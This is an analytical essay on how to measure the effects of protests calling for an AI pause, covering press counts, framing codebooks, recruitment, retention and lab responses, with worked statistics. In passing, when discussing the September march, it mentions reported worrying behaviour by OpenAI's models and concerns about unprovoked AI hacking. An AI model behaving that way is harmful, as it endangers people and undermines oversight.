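Suppose, hypothetically, that an index of searches about pausing AI rises from 20 to 35 in San Francisco after a march there, and from 20 to 28 in Seattle. The estimated effect is 15 − 8, or 7 points. The subtraction removes the effect of news that reached both cities, such as OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face that July. It also removes any effect the march had on Seattle through the national press, so the method measures only the march's local effect. The comparison between counties in the 14-movement study has the same limitation.

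Labs can serve as comparisons for each other. In September 2025, hunger strikers sat outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not OpenAI. A change at only the first two would be stronger evidence that the protests had an effect than a change at all three, which would suggest an industry-wide cause. Because there are only three companies, and they differ in leadership and commercial position, this comparison can more easily weaken a claim that the protests had an effect than establish it.

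None of these calculations works for an outcome that happens only once. Demis Hassabis voiced support for a conditional pause in January 2026, four months after the strike outside his offices, and there is no series of earlier endorsements to compare it with. To test whether the strike contributed, an analyst has to use what social scientists call process tracing, which means looking for evidence the strike would have left, such as messages, meetings or the recollections of people who were there.

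## Measuring the amount and framing of press coverage

Analysts can count press coverage day by day, though nobody appears to have published a count for the lab protests. PauseAI's organisers list outlets that covered the London march of February 2026, but the list doesn't include the total amount of coverage or a comparison with ordinary weeks.

A count of articles also doesn't measure framing, which is what a report presents as the issue, the cause and the remedy. Twenty articles about layoffs and twenty about human extinction are the same amount of coverage, but only those about extinction convey the argument most organisers of these protests want to make.

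### Building the count

The analyst first chooses a news archive. Factiva and Nexis, two subscription services, hold the text of thousands of newspapers and agency reports. Media Cloud, a free research archive, concentrates on online news. Much of the reporting on these protests comes from local sites and newsletters, such as Mission Local and Platformer, which an archive may not include. The analyst should keep the list of outlets fixed for the whole period, or newly added sources will look like a surge of interest.

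A reasonable search combines a word for protest with the name of a lab:

(protest* OR march* OR rally OR picket* OR "hunger strike") AND (OpenAI OR Anthropic OR DeepMind OR xAI)

The asterisk stands for any ending. "March" is also a month, so this search will return many irrelevant articles, and someone has to read the results. Organisers' names are even less reliable as search terms. Michaël Trazzi often appears as "Michael", and in Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause* he is "Michaebl". To estimate how much the search misses, the analyst can collect, say, 30 relevant articles by other means and count how many the search returns.

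Some results will be hard to classify. The *Los Angeles Times* article "They built AI. Now Silicon Valley workers protest its threat to jobs" (2026) describes both a picket at Anthropic by Stop the AI Race and a rally at Google's headquarters by employees who wanted protection against layoffs. An analyst studying demands for a pause would exclude the Google rally, and should write down that rule before seeing how it affects the total.

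Researchers should also fix the search period in advance. Two weeks after the event is a sensible default, since online interest in the American protests that Gethin and Pons studied faded within that time. The baseline should end before the organisers start publicising the event. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, announced the San Francisco march of 17 September 2026 two days ahead, and including such previews in the baseline would understate the march's effect. A hunger strike needs two counts, one starting on its first day and the other on its last.

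The next step is to remove duplicates. KTVU first published *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026) before the September march began, relying on an interview with one organiser. In the updated version that afternoon, Torrez (2026) reported that about two dozen people had come. If an archive saved both versions, one article could be counted twice. The analyst should keep the later version, which describes what happened rather than what the organisers planned.

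Software can find most copies by comparing the five-word sequences in two articles. If *A* and *B* are the sets of sequences in each, their overlap is

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two articles have 300 sequences each and share 240 of them, their overlap is 240/360, or 0.67, and they are almost certainly versions of the same text. The method fails when the articles are in different languages. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”*, a Romanian report on the September march, credits Euronews and follows nearly the same order as the English text from Africanews. The two probably have a common source, but they share almost no words.

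A count of press coverage should list original reports and rewrites of other outlets' stories in separate columns. A report is original if its writer attended the protest, interviewed someone or obtained a statement. Hindustan Times based its account of the July march on the San Francisco Chronicle's, while Financial Express combined the Chronicle's reporting with Mission Local's photographs, a Reuters video and Trazzi's posts. These articles brought the march to more readers, but they are not evidence that another newsroom thought it worth sending a reporter.

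### Which protests the press reports

A count of articles misses protests that no one wrote about. Researchers call this selection bias and measure it by comparing news coverage with official records. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996), in *Images of Protest*, collected permit records for demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991, then looked for each demonstration in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the evening news of three television networks. These outlets reported roughly one in eight of the demonstrations in 1982 and one in fourteen in 1991. Demonstrations were most likely to be covered if they were large or concerned an issue already receiving growing media attention.

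Local newspapers cover a larger share of events. In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, Oliver and Myers (1999) found 382 public events in a year of police records from Madison, Wisconsin, of which the city's papers had covered 32 percent. Not all of these events were protests, but the papers again favoured large ones, as well as those that involved conflict or took place in the city centre.

Most lab protests have drawn a few dozen people, so national newspapers probably miss many of them. Using press articles to identify the protests therefore inflates the average coverage per protest. Suppose organisers hold 20 protests, and five of them get eight articles each while the rest get none. An analyst who finds the protests through the articles will report an average of eight articles per protest, when the true average is two.

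To include protests that received no coverage, researchers can list protests from sources other than the press and then look for coverage of each. Organisers' calendars are the obvious place to start, though organisers may leave out unsuccessful protests. Police logs and march permits provide a check, but a small picket on the pavement may need no permit and leave no official record.

### What the reports get wrong

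Description bias is inaccuracy or distortion in published coverage. *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action* (Earl, Martin and colleagues, 2004) reviews the evidence and concludes that newspapers are fairly reliable on hard facts, such as when and where a protest took place, and less reliable on reporters' impressions and interpretations.

Coverage of the lab protests contains basic factual errors. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* says that Denys Sheremet led the London strike, fasting from 5 September 2025, and that Trazzi briefly joined. Dazed, which interviewed the strikers, reported that Trazzi began the strike and Sheremet joined him on the third day.

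Rewriting can introduce mistakes. Hindustan Times wrote that the July marchers wanted chief executives to stop developing "trading models of LLMs", presumably a slip for "training". The eyewitness account *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* says the organisers billed the London march as the largest of its kind yet. AI Productivity's *Hundreds March Through London's AI Tech Hub in Organized Anti-AI Protest* turned this into the largest in the United Kingdom.

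Original reporting needs checking too. Platformer misspelled the name of David Krueger, a computer scientist who spoke at the QuitGPT rally in March 2026, and later changed a quotation from him to match his words more closely. Analysts who code quotations should use the corrected text and record when it was corrected.

### Coding the framing

To measure framing, researchers write a codebook, a set of rules readers follow to classify each article. For these protests, the codebook needs at least three questions.

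- **Which issue leads?** The options are extinction or loss of control, jobs, energy and the environment, housing, military use, or none of these. The coder goes by the headline and, if that is unclear, the first three paragraphs.
- **Is the demand correct?** The coder compares the article with what the organisers published beforehand. The answer is "correct", "partial", "wrong" or "absent".
- **Does a lab respond?** The coder distinguishes a reply to the protest from a refusal to comment, an old quotation and no mention at all.

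For the July march, the standard is the conditional pause as worded on Stop The AI Race's event page. An article that mentions a pause but not the condition is "partial". The condition is essential to the demand because a company can easily dismiss a call to stop on its own while its competitors carry on.

Some cases will still be borderline. Pathak (2026), in *Stop the AI Race*, wrote that the marchers of 21 March wanted company leaders to commit to a "conditional pause", but did not explain the condition. One coder might rate that description correct and another partially correct, so the codebook should include this example and the rating it should receive.

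Two people then code the same articles without consulting each other. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure of reliability, because two people guessing at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of articles on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose they read 40 articles and decide whether each states the demand correctly. Both answer yes for 20 and no for 12, and they disagree on the other eight, with each coder alone in saying yes to four. They agree on 32 of 40, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each said yes 60 percent of the time, so by chance they would both say yes in 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of cases and both say no in 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. That makes *p*ₑ 0.52, and

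κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Content analysts often want at least 0.8 and accept about 0.67 for tentative conclusions. With a kappa of 0.58, the coders should discuss their disagreements, tighten the coding rules and test them on new articles.

When a category is rare, coders can agree on almost every article and still have a low kappa. Suppose each coder finds that housing leads in two of the 40 articles, but only one article is in both pairs. They agree on 38 articles, or 95 percent, but kappa is only 0.47. With so few cases, publishing the disputed articles is better than relying on the statistic.

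### The protest paradigm

Media researchers have long argued that journalists cover protests according to a formula, the protest paradigm. Journalists who follow it dwell on odd clothes, chants and clashes with police, rely on officials for accounts of events, and give little space to what the protesters want. The term goes back to Chan and Lee's *The Journalistic Paradigm on Civil Protests* (1984), a study of newspapers in Hong Kong. McLeod and Hertog's *The Manufacture of 'Public Opinion' by Reporters* (1992) found a similar pattern in coverage of anarchist protests in Minneapolis.

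The way news reports frame a protest can influence their audience. In *Framing Effects of Television News Coverage of Social Protest* (1999), McLeod and Detenber showed viewers different television reports on the same protest. Those who saw the reports most favourable to the status quo were more critical of the protesters and less supportive of their right to protest.

But not all protests get this treatment. *Adherence to the Protest Paradigm* (Boyle, McLeod and Armstrong, 2012) found that a group's tactics mattered more than its goals, and that more radical tactics attracted more negative coverage. The subject matters as well. *Protests, Media Coverage, and a Hierarchy of Social Struggle* (Kilgo and Harlow, 2019) compared protest coverage in 16 Texas newspapers and found that reports on protests against racism were more dismissive than those on protests about immigrants' rights, health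 or the environment.

*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Welborn, 2026), published on the conservative site HotAir, is the clearest example of the paradigm in coverage of the lab protests. Its headline emphasises spectacle and dismisses the protesters' concerns. Platformer's column on the QuitGPT rally also opens with spectacle, describing chants and an organiser in a cardboard robot mask, but it gives most of its space to the protesters' own arguments. Its writer did doubt that their varied complaints amounted to a coalition. A coder who read only the opening would misclassify the column.

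The codebook should record an article's tone separately from whether it reports the protesters' demand accurately. Financial Express, for example, called the July marchers "AI-hating" and mentioned their expletives about Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it also quoted their demand word for word.

### Three protests in a small sample

The table applies the codebook's first two questions to six original reports, two for each protest, based on each report's headline and opening passages. The sample is illustrative, and a full count would include other reports, such as the San Francisco Chronicle's on the July march.

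| Protest | Report | Published | Demand | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | Business Insider | About 8 Sept 2025 | Partial: a halt, without Trazzi's condition | Threat to humanity |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | The San Francisco Standard | 14 Sept 2025 | Correct for Reichstadter, whose demand it quotes | Harm to society |
| London march, 28 February 2026 | *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* | Early March 2026 | Absent: chants only | Mixed, from online slop to extinction |
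| London march, 28 February 2026 | Platformer | Early March 2026 | Absent: "anti-AI protest" | Military use |
| San Francisco march, 11 July 2026 | Hunter, for Mission Local | 11 July 2026 | Partial: a "Pause AI" banner, no condition | The race between companies |
| San Francisco march, 11 July 2026 | Los Angeles Times | 22 July 2026 | Partial: a pause and a treaty, no condition | Jobs, then the threat to humanity |

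Only Trazzi made his demand conditional on other companies halting, and some reports merged his demand with Guido Reichstadter's. *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), a copy of Business Insider's report, said both men demanded a halt to AI development and left out the condition. Particle.news made the opposite error by using a headline about a coordinated pause, which fits only Trazzi's demand. The San Francisco Standard avoided the problem for Reichstadter by quoting him. The coverage did convey the danger to humanity. Business Insider's report opens with it, and Dazed presented the fast as an attempt to prevent a catastrophe.

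The London march was harder to summarise because its two main organisers had different aims. The eyewitness account *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026) opens with shouts of "Pull the plug!" and a woman wearing a homemade billboard on her head. That opening fits the protest paradigm, but it also fairly describes a crowd whose concerns ranged from abusive images to killer robots. Transformer's report did explain the citizens' assemblies that Pull the Plug wanted, while Platformer covered the march in one sentence.

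Neither original report on the July march mentions the proposed conditional pause in its opening. Hunter published photographs with brief text, which left little room for a policy proposal. The Los Angeles Times had more room and covered the protests in a story about layoffs, with a headline that mentioned jobs before humanity. It interviewed Hunter Glenn, a copywriter who lost his job after his employer adopted AI tools, but Glenn said he worried more about civilisation than about jobs.

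None of the six leads with energy or housing. Financial Express mentioned rising rents and environmental harm among the marchers' concerns, but put layoffs in its headline.

The labs seldom respond. According to Particle.news, Anthropic and DeepMind did not immediately comment on the hunger strikes, and the Los Angeles Times got no reply from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. The Times quoted an online post in which Demis Hassabis recommended "cautious optimism". He published it three days after the July march, but nothing in the article suggests he was answering the marchers. Counting such a quotation as a reply would make the labs look more responsive than they were.

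Coverage of the hunger strikes lasted longest. Reichstadter had been fasting for almost two weeks when the Standard's report appeared. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* discussed the strikes again that November, though an alleged threat against OpenAI prompted the article. Ten months after Trazzi's fast, the Los Angeles Times and Financial Express still used it to introduce him. Trazzi had told Transformer that a one-day protest does not put pressure on a company, and that protesters have to come every day and be annoying. The lasting coverage is consistent with his view, although a hunger strike is also a more unusual story than a march.

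The sample contains no reports on the London march from more than a week after it took place, though newspapers kept using pictures of its placards. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the July march in one sentence 11 days afterwards. A new picket and a wave of layoffs prompted that article, so the mention is weak evidence that the march stayed in the news by itself.

### New coverage or a share of the old

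A comparison with placebo dates has to use all coverage of AI risk, whether or not it mentions protesters. Articles about the protest itself are no use for this comparison, because there are none on placebo dates, when no march took place.

Suppose an archive contains 200 articles on AI risk from the week before a march and 206 from the week after, and 12 of the 206 mention the march. If the total would otherwise have stayed at 200, the march added six articles. The other six that mention it either replaced articles on AI risk that editors would have run anyway or were those same articles with a mention of the march added. If the total commonly changes by 20 from one week to the next, many placebo dates will show a rise larger than six, so even that increase may be due to chance.

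A protest can therefore get plenty of coverage without increasing coverage of its cause. McCarthy, McPhail and Smith's finding about issues already in the news makes this likely, and much of the reporting on the lab protests fits this pattern. Platformer's column on the QuitGPT rally was mainly about the dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract. Later in March 2026, Campbell's headline about the march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also mentioned the White House's new framework for AI policy.

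The September march coincided with even more AI news. Africanews connected it to OpenAI's disclosure of six cases of worrying behaviour by its models, and KTVU connected it to concerns about "unprovoked hacking". Barmann mentioned Amodei's call for a slowdown and OpenAI's postponed stock market listing. The route also passed Dreamforce, a conference with about 43,000 visitors where Altman and Amodei were speaking. Choosing that day made sense for publicity, but it makes the march's effect on coverage harder to isolate, because reporters were in the area and AI was already in the news. Comparing the coverage with that of ordinary Thursdays would be misleading. Earlier Dreamforce weeks would be a better comparison, but there are few of them and none had the same news.

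The July march is the least confounded of the three San Francisco marches of 2026. OpenAI did not disclose its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion until later that month, so reports from the first few days cannot have depended on that disclosure. Hunter's photographs, the Chronicle's report and the articles that drew on them probably would not have existed without the march. They were a small addition to coverage, and layoffs were already in the news.

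Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, credits Insulate Britain's roadblocks with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, according to Transformer. But insulation was an obscure subject, while AI risk was already receiving heavy coverage in 2026, so protests about AI had less room to increase attention.

Even when a protest doesn't prompt a story, it may affect the framing. Platformer would probably have written about the Pentagon contract anyway, but its column might not have included Krueger's warning that AI "will kill everybody" if he hadn't been speaking outside OpenAI that Tuesday. An analyst can look for this effect by checking whether articles on a running story mention extinction or a pause more often when they also mention a protest. A difference would suggest an effect but not prove it, because reporters who seek out protesters may already be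 more interested in those ideas.

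## Measuring recruitment and the growth of protest groups

Organisers hope that some people who see or read about a protest will join the next one. They could check this with their sign-up lists, but they have published little beyond attendance figures. According to da Rui and Fournes, PauseAI could not track participation in its campaigns until it adopted Activoice, a tool for emailing politicians, some time after a change of leadership in December 2025.

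### What counts as a recruit

A recruit can be anyone from a person who entered an email address in a form to the founder of a new chapter, so an assessor should count at least six types of recruit separately.

| Measure | Who counts | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups | Anyone who registers for an event or applies to volunteer | Web forms, without duplicates |
| First-time attenders | People at their first AI protest | A short survey of, say, every fifth person in the crowd |
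| Returners | People who come to a second event within six months | Check-in lists, linked by email address |
| Organisers | Volunteers who work at least three hours a month behind the scenes | Task logs |
| Donors | People who give money, with monthly donors in a separate column | Payment records |
| Chapters | Local groups that held an event in the past three months | Event calendars |

Someone could truthfully put the size of PauseAI UK at about 20, 100 or 300 people, depending on who is counted. Miller (2026), in *One year of PauseAI UK*, estimates that his organisation has about 20 volunteers who spend more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably turn up when asked. About 300 people joined the London march that it co-organised in February 2026.

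Definitions of a dedicated volunteer also vary. Miller hopes to have 10,000 "highly dedicated volunteers" one day. When a commenter asked how realistic that was and suggested counting people who give more than five hours a week, Miller replied that he would count anyone who gives five hours a month, including time spent at protests. Miller's definition requires less than a quarter of the time, so a group should choose a definition before it starts counting.

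Chapter counts can mislead because closures are easy to miss. Da Rui and Fournes count more than 15 national groups, but they acknowledge that early groups sometimes folded when one or two key volunteers got busy or moved away. A list of every group founded would still include them, so it could never shrink. PauseAI's first coordinated campaign produced "thousands" of emails to politicians across fourteen countries, but that doesn't show how many people took part, because one supporter can send several.

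### Crediting a recruit to a protest

The easiest way to link a recruit to a protest is to print a different web address on each event's leaflets and count the sign-ups from each. This misses people who look the group up later, so the sign-up form should also ask how they first heard of the group and what made them join now. Both questions are needed because someone may have known about PauseAI for two years and joined only after walking past a march.

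When asked what led them to join, many recruits will answer "a friend". Da Rui and Fournes cite research showing that movements recruit mainly through existing relationships, such as Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Everyone who applied already believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mostly in their ties to other participants and their experience of organising. A useful follow-up question is therefore whether the friend had been to a protest.

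Even accurate answers don't measure the effect of a protest, because a person who joined at a march in July might otherwise have joined in August. The analyst also needs to check whether total sign-ups rose above their usual level. About 200 people apply to volunteer with PauseAI each month. If they apply independently of one another, the difference between two ordinary months will exceed

1.96 × √(200 + 200) ≈ 39

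only one time in 20. A protest by a few dozen people would have to bring in about one new applicant per participant to stand out. In practice it would need even more, because news about AI brings in applicants in bunches.

A protest could also attract many sign-ups without adding any active volunteers, if nobody had time to train them. Da Rui and Fournes say that newcomers are arriving faster than the federation can take them in.

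A group can establish how its choice of advert affects the response by randomising who sees which one. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes an experiment that three researchers ran with Extinction Rebellion UK, reaching more than 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. They compared an urgent appeal with a polite invitation to local climate events. Because chance decided who saw which advert, a clear difference in response must come from the advert. The same design could show which message brings people to a march, but not how the march itself affects recruitment.

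At PauseAI UK, recruitment often comes before the protest. Miller finds it easier to sign people up for a conference or talk, and then encourages them to register for a protest held around the same time. About 60 volunteers from around the world attended PauseAI's first training conference in London in June 2025, and volunteers held a protest during it. The protest at DeepMind that month drew a few dozen people, many of whom were probably already volunteers.

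### Retention after three and six months

A sign-up is worth little to a group if the person never comes back. To measure retention, the analyst puts everyone who joined in the same month, or at the same event, into a cohort and follows them:

*R*ₖ = (members of the cohort still active after *k* months) / (everyone in the cohort)

"Active" needs a fixed definition, such as having attended an event or completed a task in the past 60 days. Three months is long enough for the excitement of a march to wear off, and six months usually gives people a chance to attend another march.

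Suppose a march brings in 60 extra sign-ups and 15 percent of them, or nine people, are still active after six months. The margin of error for a group this small is about 9 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 24 percent. Organisers would have to pool data from several protests to learn whether people who join at a march stay longer than people who join in a quiet month.

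Retention also changes the meaning of a growing crowd. If *r* is the share of one protest's crowd that returns for the next,

next attendance = *r* × last attendance + newcomers

A group that wants to grow from 300 people to 600 needs 360 newcomers if 80 percent of the original participants return, but 480 if only 40 percent do. The attendance figures would be the same for a group with a loyal core and one that has to replace most of its participants each time.

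Neither Miller nor da Rui and Fournes give a retention rate. Miller says that social events keep people involved "for months and years". This may well be true of the people he still sees, but those who left are harder to notice.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' post, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The director had joined after reading about AI risk online and discussing it in private, rather than through a protest. To learn whether its protests recruit people to its own cause, a group could ask newcomers what worries them most, then compare the answers of those who stay and those who leave.

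### What the groups cost

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. Up to the time Miller wrote, the global organisation had paid for all of it, so adding this money to PauseAI's global spending would count it twice. PauseAI says it has spent at most $600,000 in total since 2023. Da Rui and Fournes present that sum as evidence of efficiency, since it paid for three years of work in more than 15 countries.

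The budget leaves out a lot of unpaid work. Fournes, now the chief executive, worked for PauseAI full-time for two years without pay, and most of the people who built the national chapters were volunteers too. The budget is a fair measure of what donors paid, but it understates what the work would cost a group that had to hire everyone.

Dividing PauseAI UK's annual cost by its 100 or so reliable participants gives about £1,000 each. That is not the price of a recruit, because the same budget also paid for lobbying, a letter signed by 63 politicians and two conferences. The more useful figure is

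cost per added volunteer = (cost of the protest) / (volunteers who would not otherwise have joined)

Nobody has published either number for a lab protest. PauseAI's French chapter may be the easiest place to start, since it has more than 100 paying members and their payment records would show when each member joined and how long they stayed.

### Doubling every seven months

The best-known growth figure for these groups is PauseAI UK's estimate that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. If attendance goes from *N*₁ to *N*₂ in *t* months, the doubling time is

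*T* = *t* / log₂(*N*₂ / *N*₁)

Miller wrote that about a year earlier, around May 2025, the group's largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The London march drew about 300 in February 2026. Going from 50 to 300 in nine months is 2.6 doublings, or one every 3.5 months, which is twice as fast as he claims.

In the table, 5 stands for the "handful" of people at PauseAI's first protest and 36 for the "few dozen" at DeepMind in June 2025. Other reasonable numbers would give different rates.

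| Start | End, February 2026 | Months | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, about May 2025 | 300, the usual figure for the march | 9 | 3.5 months |
| 50, about May 2025 | 500, Pull the Plug's figure for the whole day | 9 | 2.7 months |
| 50, about May 2025 | 150, half the march | 9 | 5.7 months |
| 36, June 2025 | 300 | 8 | 2.6 months |
| 5, May 2023 | 300 | 33 | 5.6 months |
| 5, May 2023 | 150 | 33 | 6.7 months |

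The nine-month calculation probably overstates the speed of growth. The protest with fewer than 50 people happened before May 2025, so the real interval was longer. If a crowd of 50 had gathered in August 2024, the doubling time would be seven months.

Using 150 instead of 300 makes sense because the march was a joint event, and Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug were equally represented. When a commenter raised this, Miller agreed that 300 may overstate the trend. But he thought 150 was somewhat low, since PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many people came for both.

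Seven months is therefore a defensible estimate of the doubling time over the whole period since 2023. Miller said that he did not mean it as a specific number, and that his main point was that the protests are growing and the growth is accelerating. The evidence for acceleration is weaker, because it depends heavily on one march. From the handful in 2023 to the few dozen in June 2025, attendance doubled about every nine months. If the London march had drawn 100 people for PauseAI instead of 150 or 300, the last doubling would have taken over five months instead of three or four.

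Attendance also depends on how much work the organisers put in. Miller said that a protest in February 2025 was unusually small because he was busy and put much less effort into it, and that turnout always correlates strongly with the work spent organising. He largely ran the group alone in early 2025, but a year later he had a deputy director and several committed volunteers. The larger crowds may therefore partly reflect more hours of organising, so an assessor should record those hours along with attendance.

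### San Francisco and the largest event of the year

The same formula gives a steep decline in attendance at Stop the AI Race's marches in San Francisco. If 200 people attended on 11 July 2026, which is close to the lowest estimate, and two dozen attended on 17 September, as KTVU reported, attendance halved every 22 days. At that rate, it would fall below one person by the end of the year.

That forecast is absurd, but it follows from the same method as a forecast of doubling crowds. The July march was on a Saturday and the September one on a Thursday, when many people have to work. The organisers had also changed their demand, from a conditional pause to a declaration of emergency by the city. The two events are too different to show that the movement had shrunk by nearly nine-tenths, but they do show how much turnout can vary within ten weeks.

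When turnout varies this much, comparing the largest protest of each year exaggerates growth. Suppose that four protests in five draw 40 people and the fifth, by luck, draws 200. A group that holds one protest a year can expect its largest to average

0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 72

If the group starts holding five protests a year, the chance that at least one draws 200 people is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. The expected size of the year's largest protest doubles to about 148, although the typical protest is no bigger.

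Comparing all-time records also hides declines, because a record can never fall. PauseAI UK compares two records, the largest protest before 2025 and the largest ever. If the San Francisco organisers used the same method, their July protest would remain the record and the smaller September protest would be left out.

An analyst should plot every protest, including the failures, and fit a trend to all of them. It helps to compare similar protests, such as weekend marches by the same organiser in the same city, but few groups have held enough of these. Stop the AI Race's March and July marches are a good pair to compare, but the published attendance counts disagree too much to give a useful growth rate.

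A prediction made in advance tests a growth trend better than a curve fitted afterwards. Miller announced that PauseAI UK aimed to hold another London protest at least twice as large as February's, or about 600 people. None of the main lab protests from March to November 2026 took place in London, so they cannot confirm or refute the trend he described.

### Growth that would have happened anyway

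Miller expects PauseAI UK to grow mainly because AI improves. He assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying about superhuman AI, and that these thresholds follow a bell curve across the population, so more people will pass their threshold as AI advances. He sees his group's job as organising people who are already worried, and leaves most of the persuading to others.

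If he is right, PauseAI UK would have grown even without the London march, and an analyst who credits its protests with all the sign-ups that followed would overstate their effect.

The bell curve also predicts very fast growth at first, with or without protests. Suppose the evidence now convinces only the 0.13 percent of people whose threshold is at least 3 standard deviations below the average. If progress moves that cutoff to 2.5 standard deviations, the share rises to 0.62 percent, nearly five times as many. A later move of the same size, from 1 standard deviation to 0.5, only roughly doubles the share, from 16 to 31 percent. Rapid early growth is therefore weak evidence that the protests caused it, and a poor guide to later growth.

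The model may be wrong, because concern about AI in Pew's national polls barely changed between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved greatly. But the few people likely to join a protest group could have become more worried without noticeably changing the national average.

As evidence that PauseAI UK makes a difference, Miller points out that London had consistently held the largest AI protests of any city since 2023, but he adds that there are "a million confounders". London has Google DeepMind's headquarters and hundreds of AI safety researchers, which would make large protests likely there under almost any organiser. San Francisco may also have overtaken London that July.

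The Tea Party study is still the strongest evidence that protests can recruit people. It found more organisers the following year in counties where it had not rained on the 2009 rallies. This makes it plausible that lab protests recruit people too, but gives no estimate of how many.

### The gap between concern and participation

Many more people worry about AI than protest about it. Social Change Lab calls this a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on Manifund to fund a message experiment. It means that the AI safety movement cannot turn passive concern into active participation. The group had written in 2025, in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, that no mass mobilisation over AI existed. It said a movement needs shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities.

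An AI-generated abstract of its longer report, *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025), describes the movement as small, concentrated in the Global North and divided between those who work on present harms and those who work on extinction risk. The abstract puts funding for civic safety initiatives at less than 0.1 percent of global AI funding. This share is a poor measure of the movement's size, since almost any civic group's budget would look tiny next to that of an industry that builds data centres.

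Attendance as a share of population is more informative. The London march drew about 0.003 percent of the city's roughly 9 million residents. The Tea Party rallies drew an average of 0.16 percent of the population, a share nearly 50 times as large. In London, that would be about 14,000 people. This is a demanding comparison, because the Tea Party was an unusually successful movement.

One explanation, from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US as quoted in Transformer, is that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Another possibility is that political messages about AI change what people want from government without leading them to act.

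In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. In October and November 2024, they randomly assigned participants to read either no statement or one of three statements about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

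The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent among those who read no statement, but had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. The optimistic statement reduced willingness to sign by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5, from a baseline of 45 percent. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation.

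That conclusion is too broad to apply to the lab protests. Of the three statements, the pessimistic one is the closest to what protesters say, and it did not put people off. None of the statements concerned extinction or a pause, and reading a politician's words on a screen is unlike meeting a crowd in the street. The survey also predates all the large lab marches, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. The survey does suggest that a protest could win people over to regulation without recruiting any of them. But in a follow-up with 2,991 participants about two months later, even the change in policy views had disappeared.

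The experiment is most useful for its evidence on how to measure recruitment. Almost 43 percent of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did when the survey gave them a link at the end. About 14 times as many people said they would sign as actually signed. If people in every group followed through at that rate, a 3 percentage point drop in willingness would reduce signatures by about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers could not check whether the rate was the same in every group, because they could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read.

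A later British trial got far more signatures. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in March 2026 Social Change Lab had 3,467 adults read about different AI harms, and that over a quarter signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index of how much each harm made people willing to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Participants in such a trial may sign because they have just read about the subject, so the share who signed is a poor guide to how many passers-by a protest would recruit. The ranking is more relevant, and it suggests that groups that lead with extinction would recruit more people by leading with other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, also argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained mobilisation.

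The LessWrong post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory, comparing the 300 people at the London march with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes most of an afternoon, much longer than signing a petition. If the ratio of intentions to signatures in the Battiston experiment is any guide, far fewer than 1,800 Pennsylvanians would have been willing to march.

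## Testing whether a lab changed its words or policy because of a protest

A protest that recruits nobody can still succeed if the company does what the protesters want. To test whether this happened, an assessor has to establish how much the company changed its words or policy and whether the protest contributed to the change.

### From silence to changed conduct

Companies can respond to a protest in roughly five ways, listed here from the weakest to the strongest.

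| Response | What counts | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No reply to the protesters or to reporters who ask about them | Dated requests for comment |
| Acknowledgement | The company confirms that it knows of the protest, or accepts a letter | The company's exact words |
| Sympathetic statement | An executive agrees with some part of the demand | A full recording, including the question |
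| Written policy | The company publishes a rule or a commitment | Every dated version of the document |
| Changed conduct | The company stops, delays or tests something that it otherwise would not have | Confirmation from outside the company |

A lab's response counts as a concession only if it is a written policy or a change in conduct that meets at least part of the demand. A published promise to pause if every other lab pauses would count as written policy, even though no lab would stop training until the others agreed.

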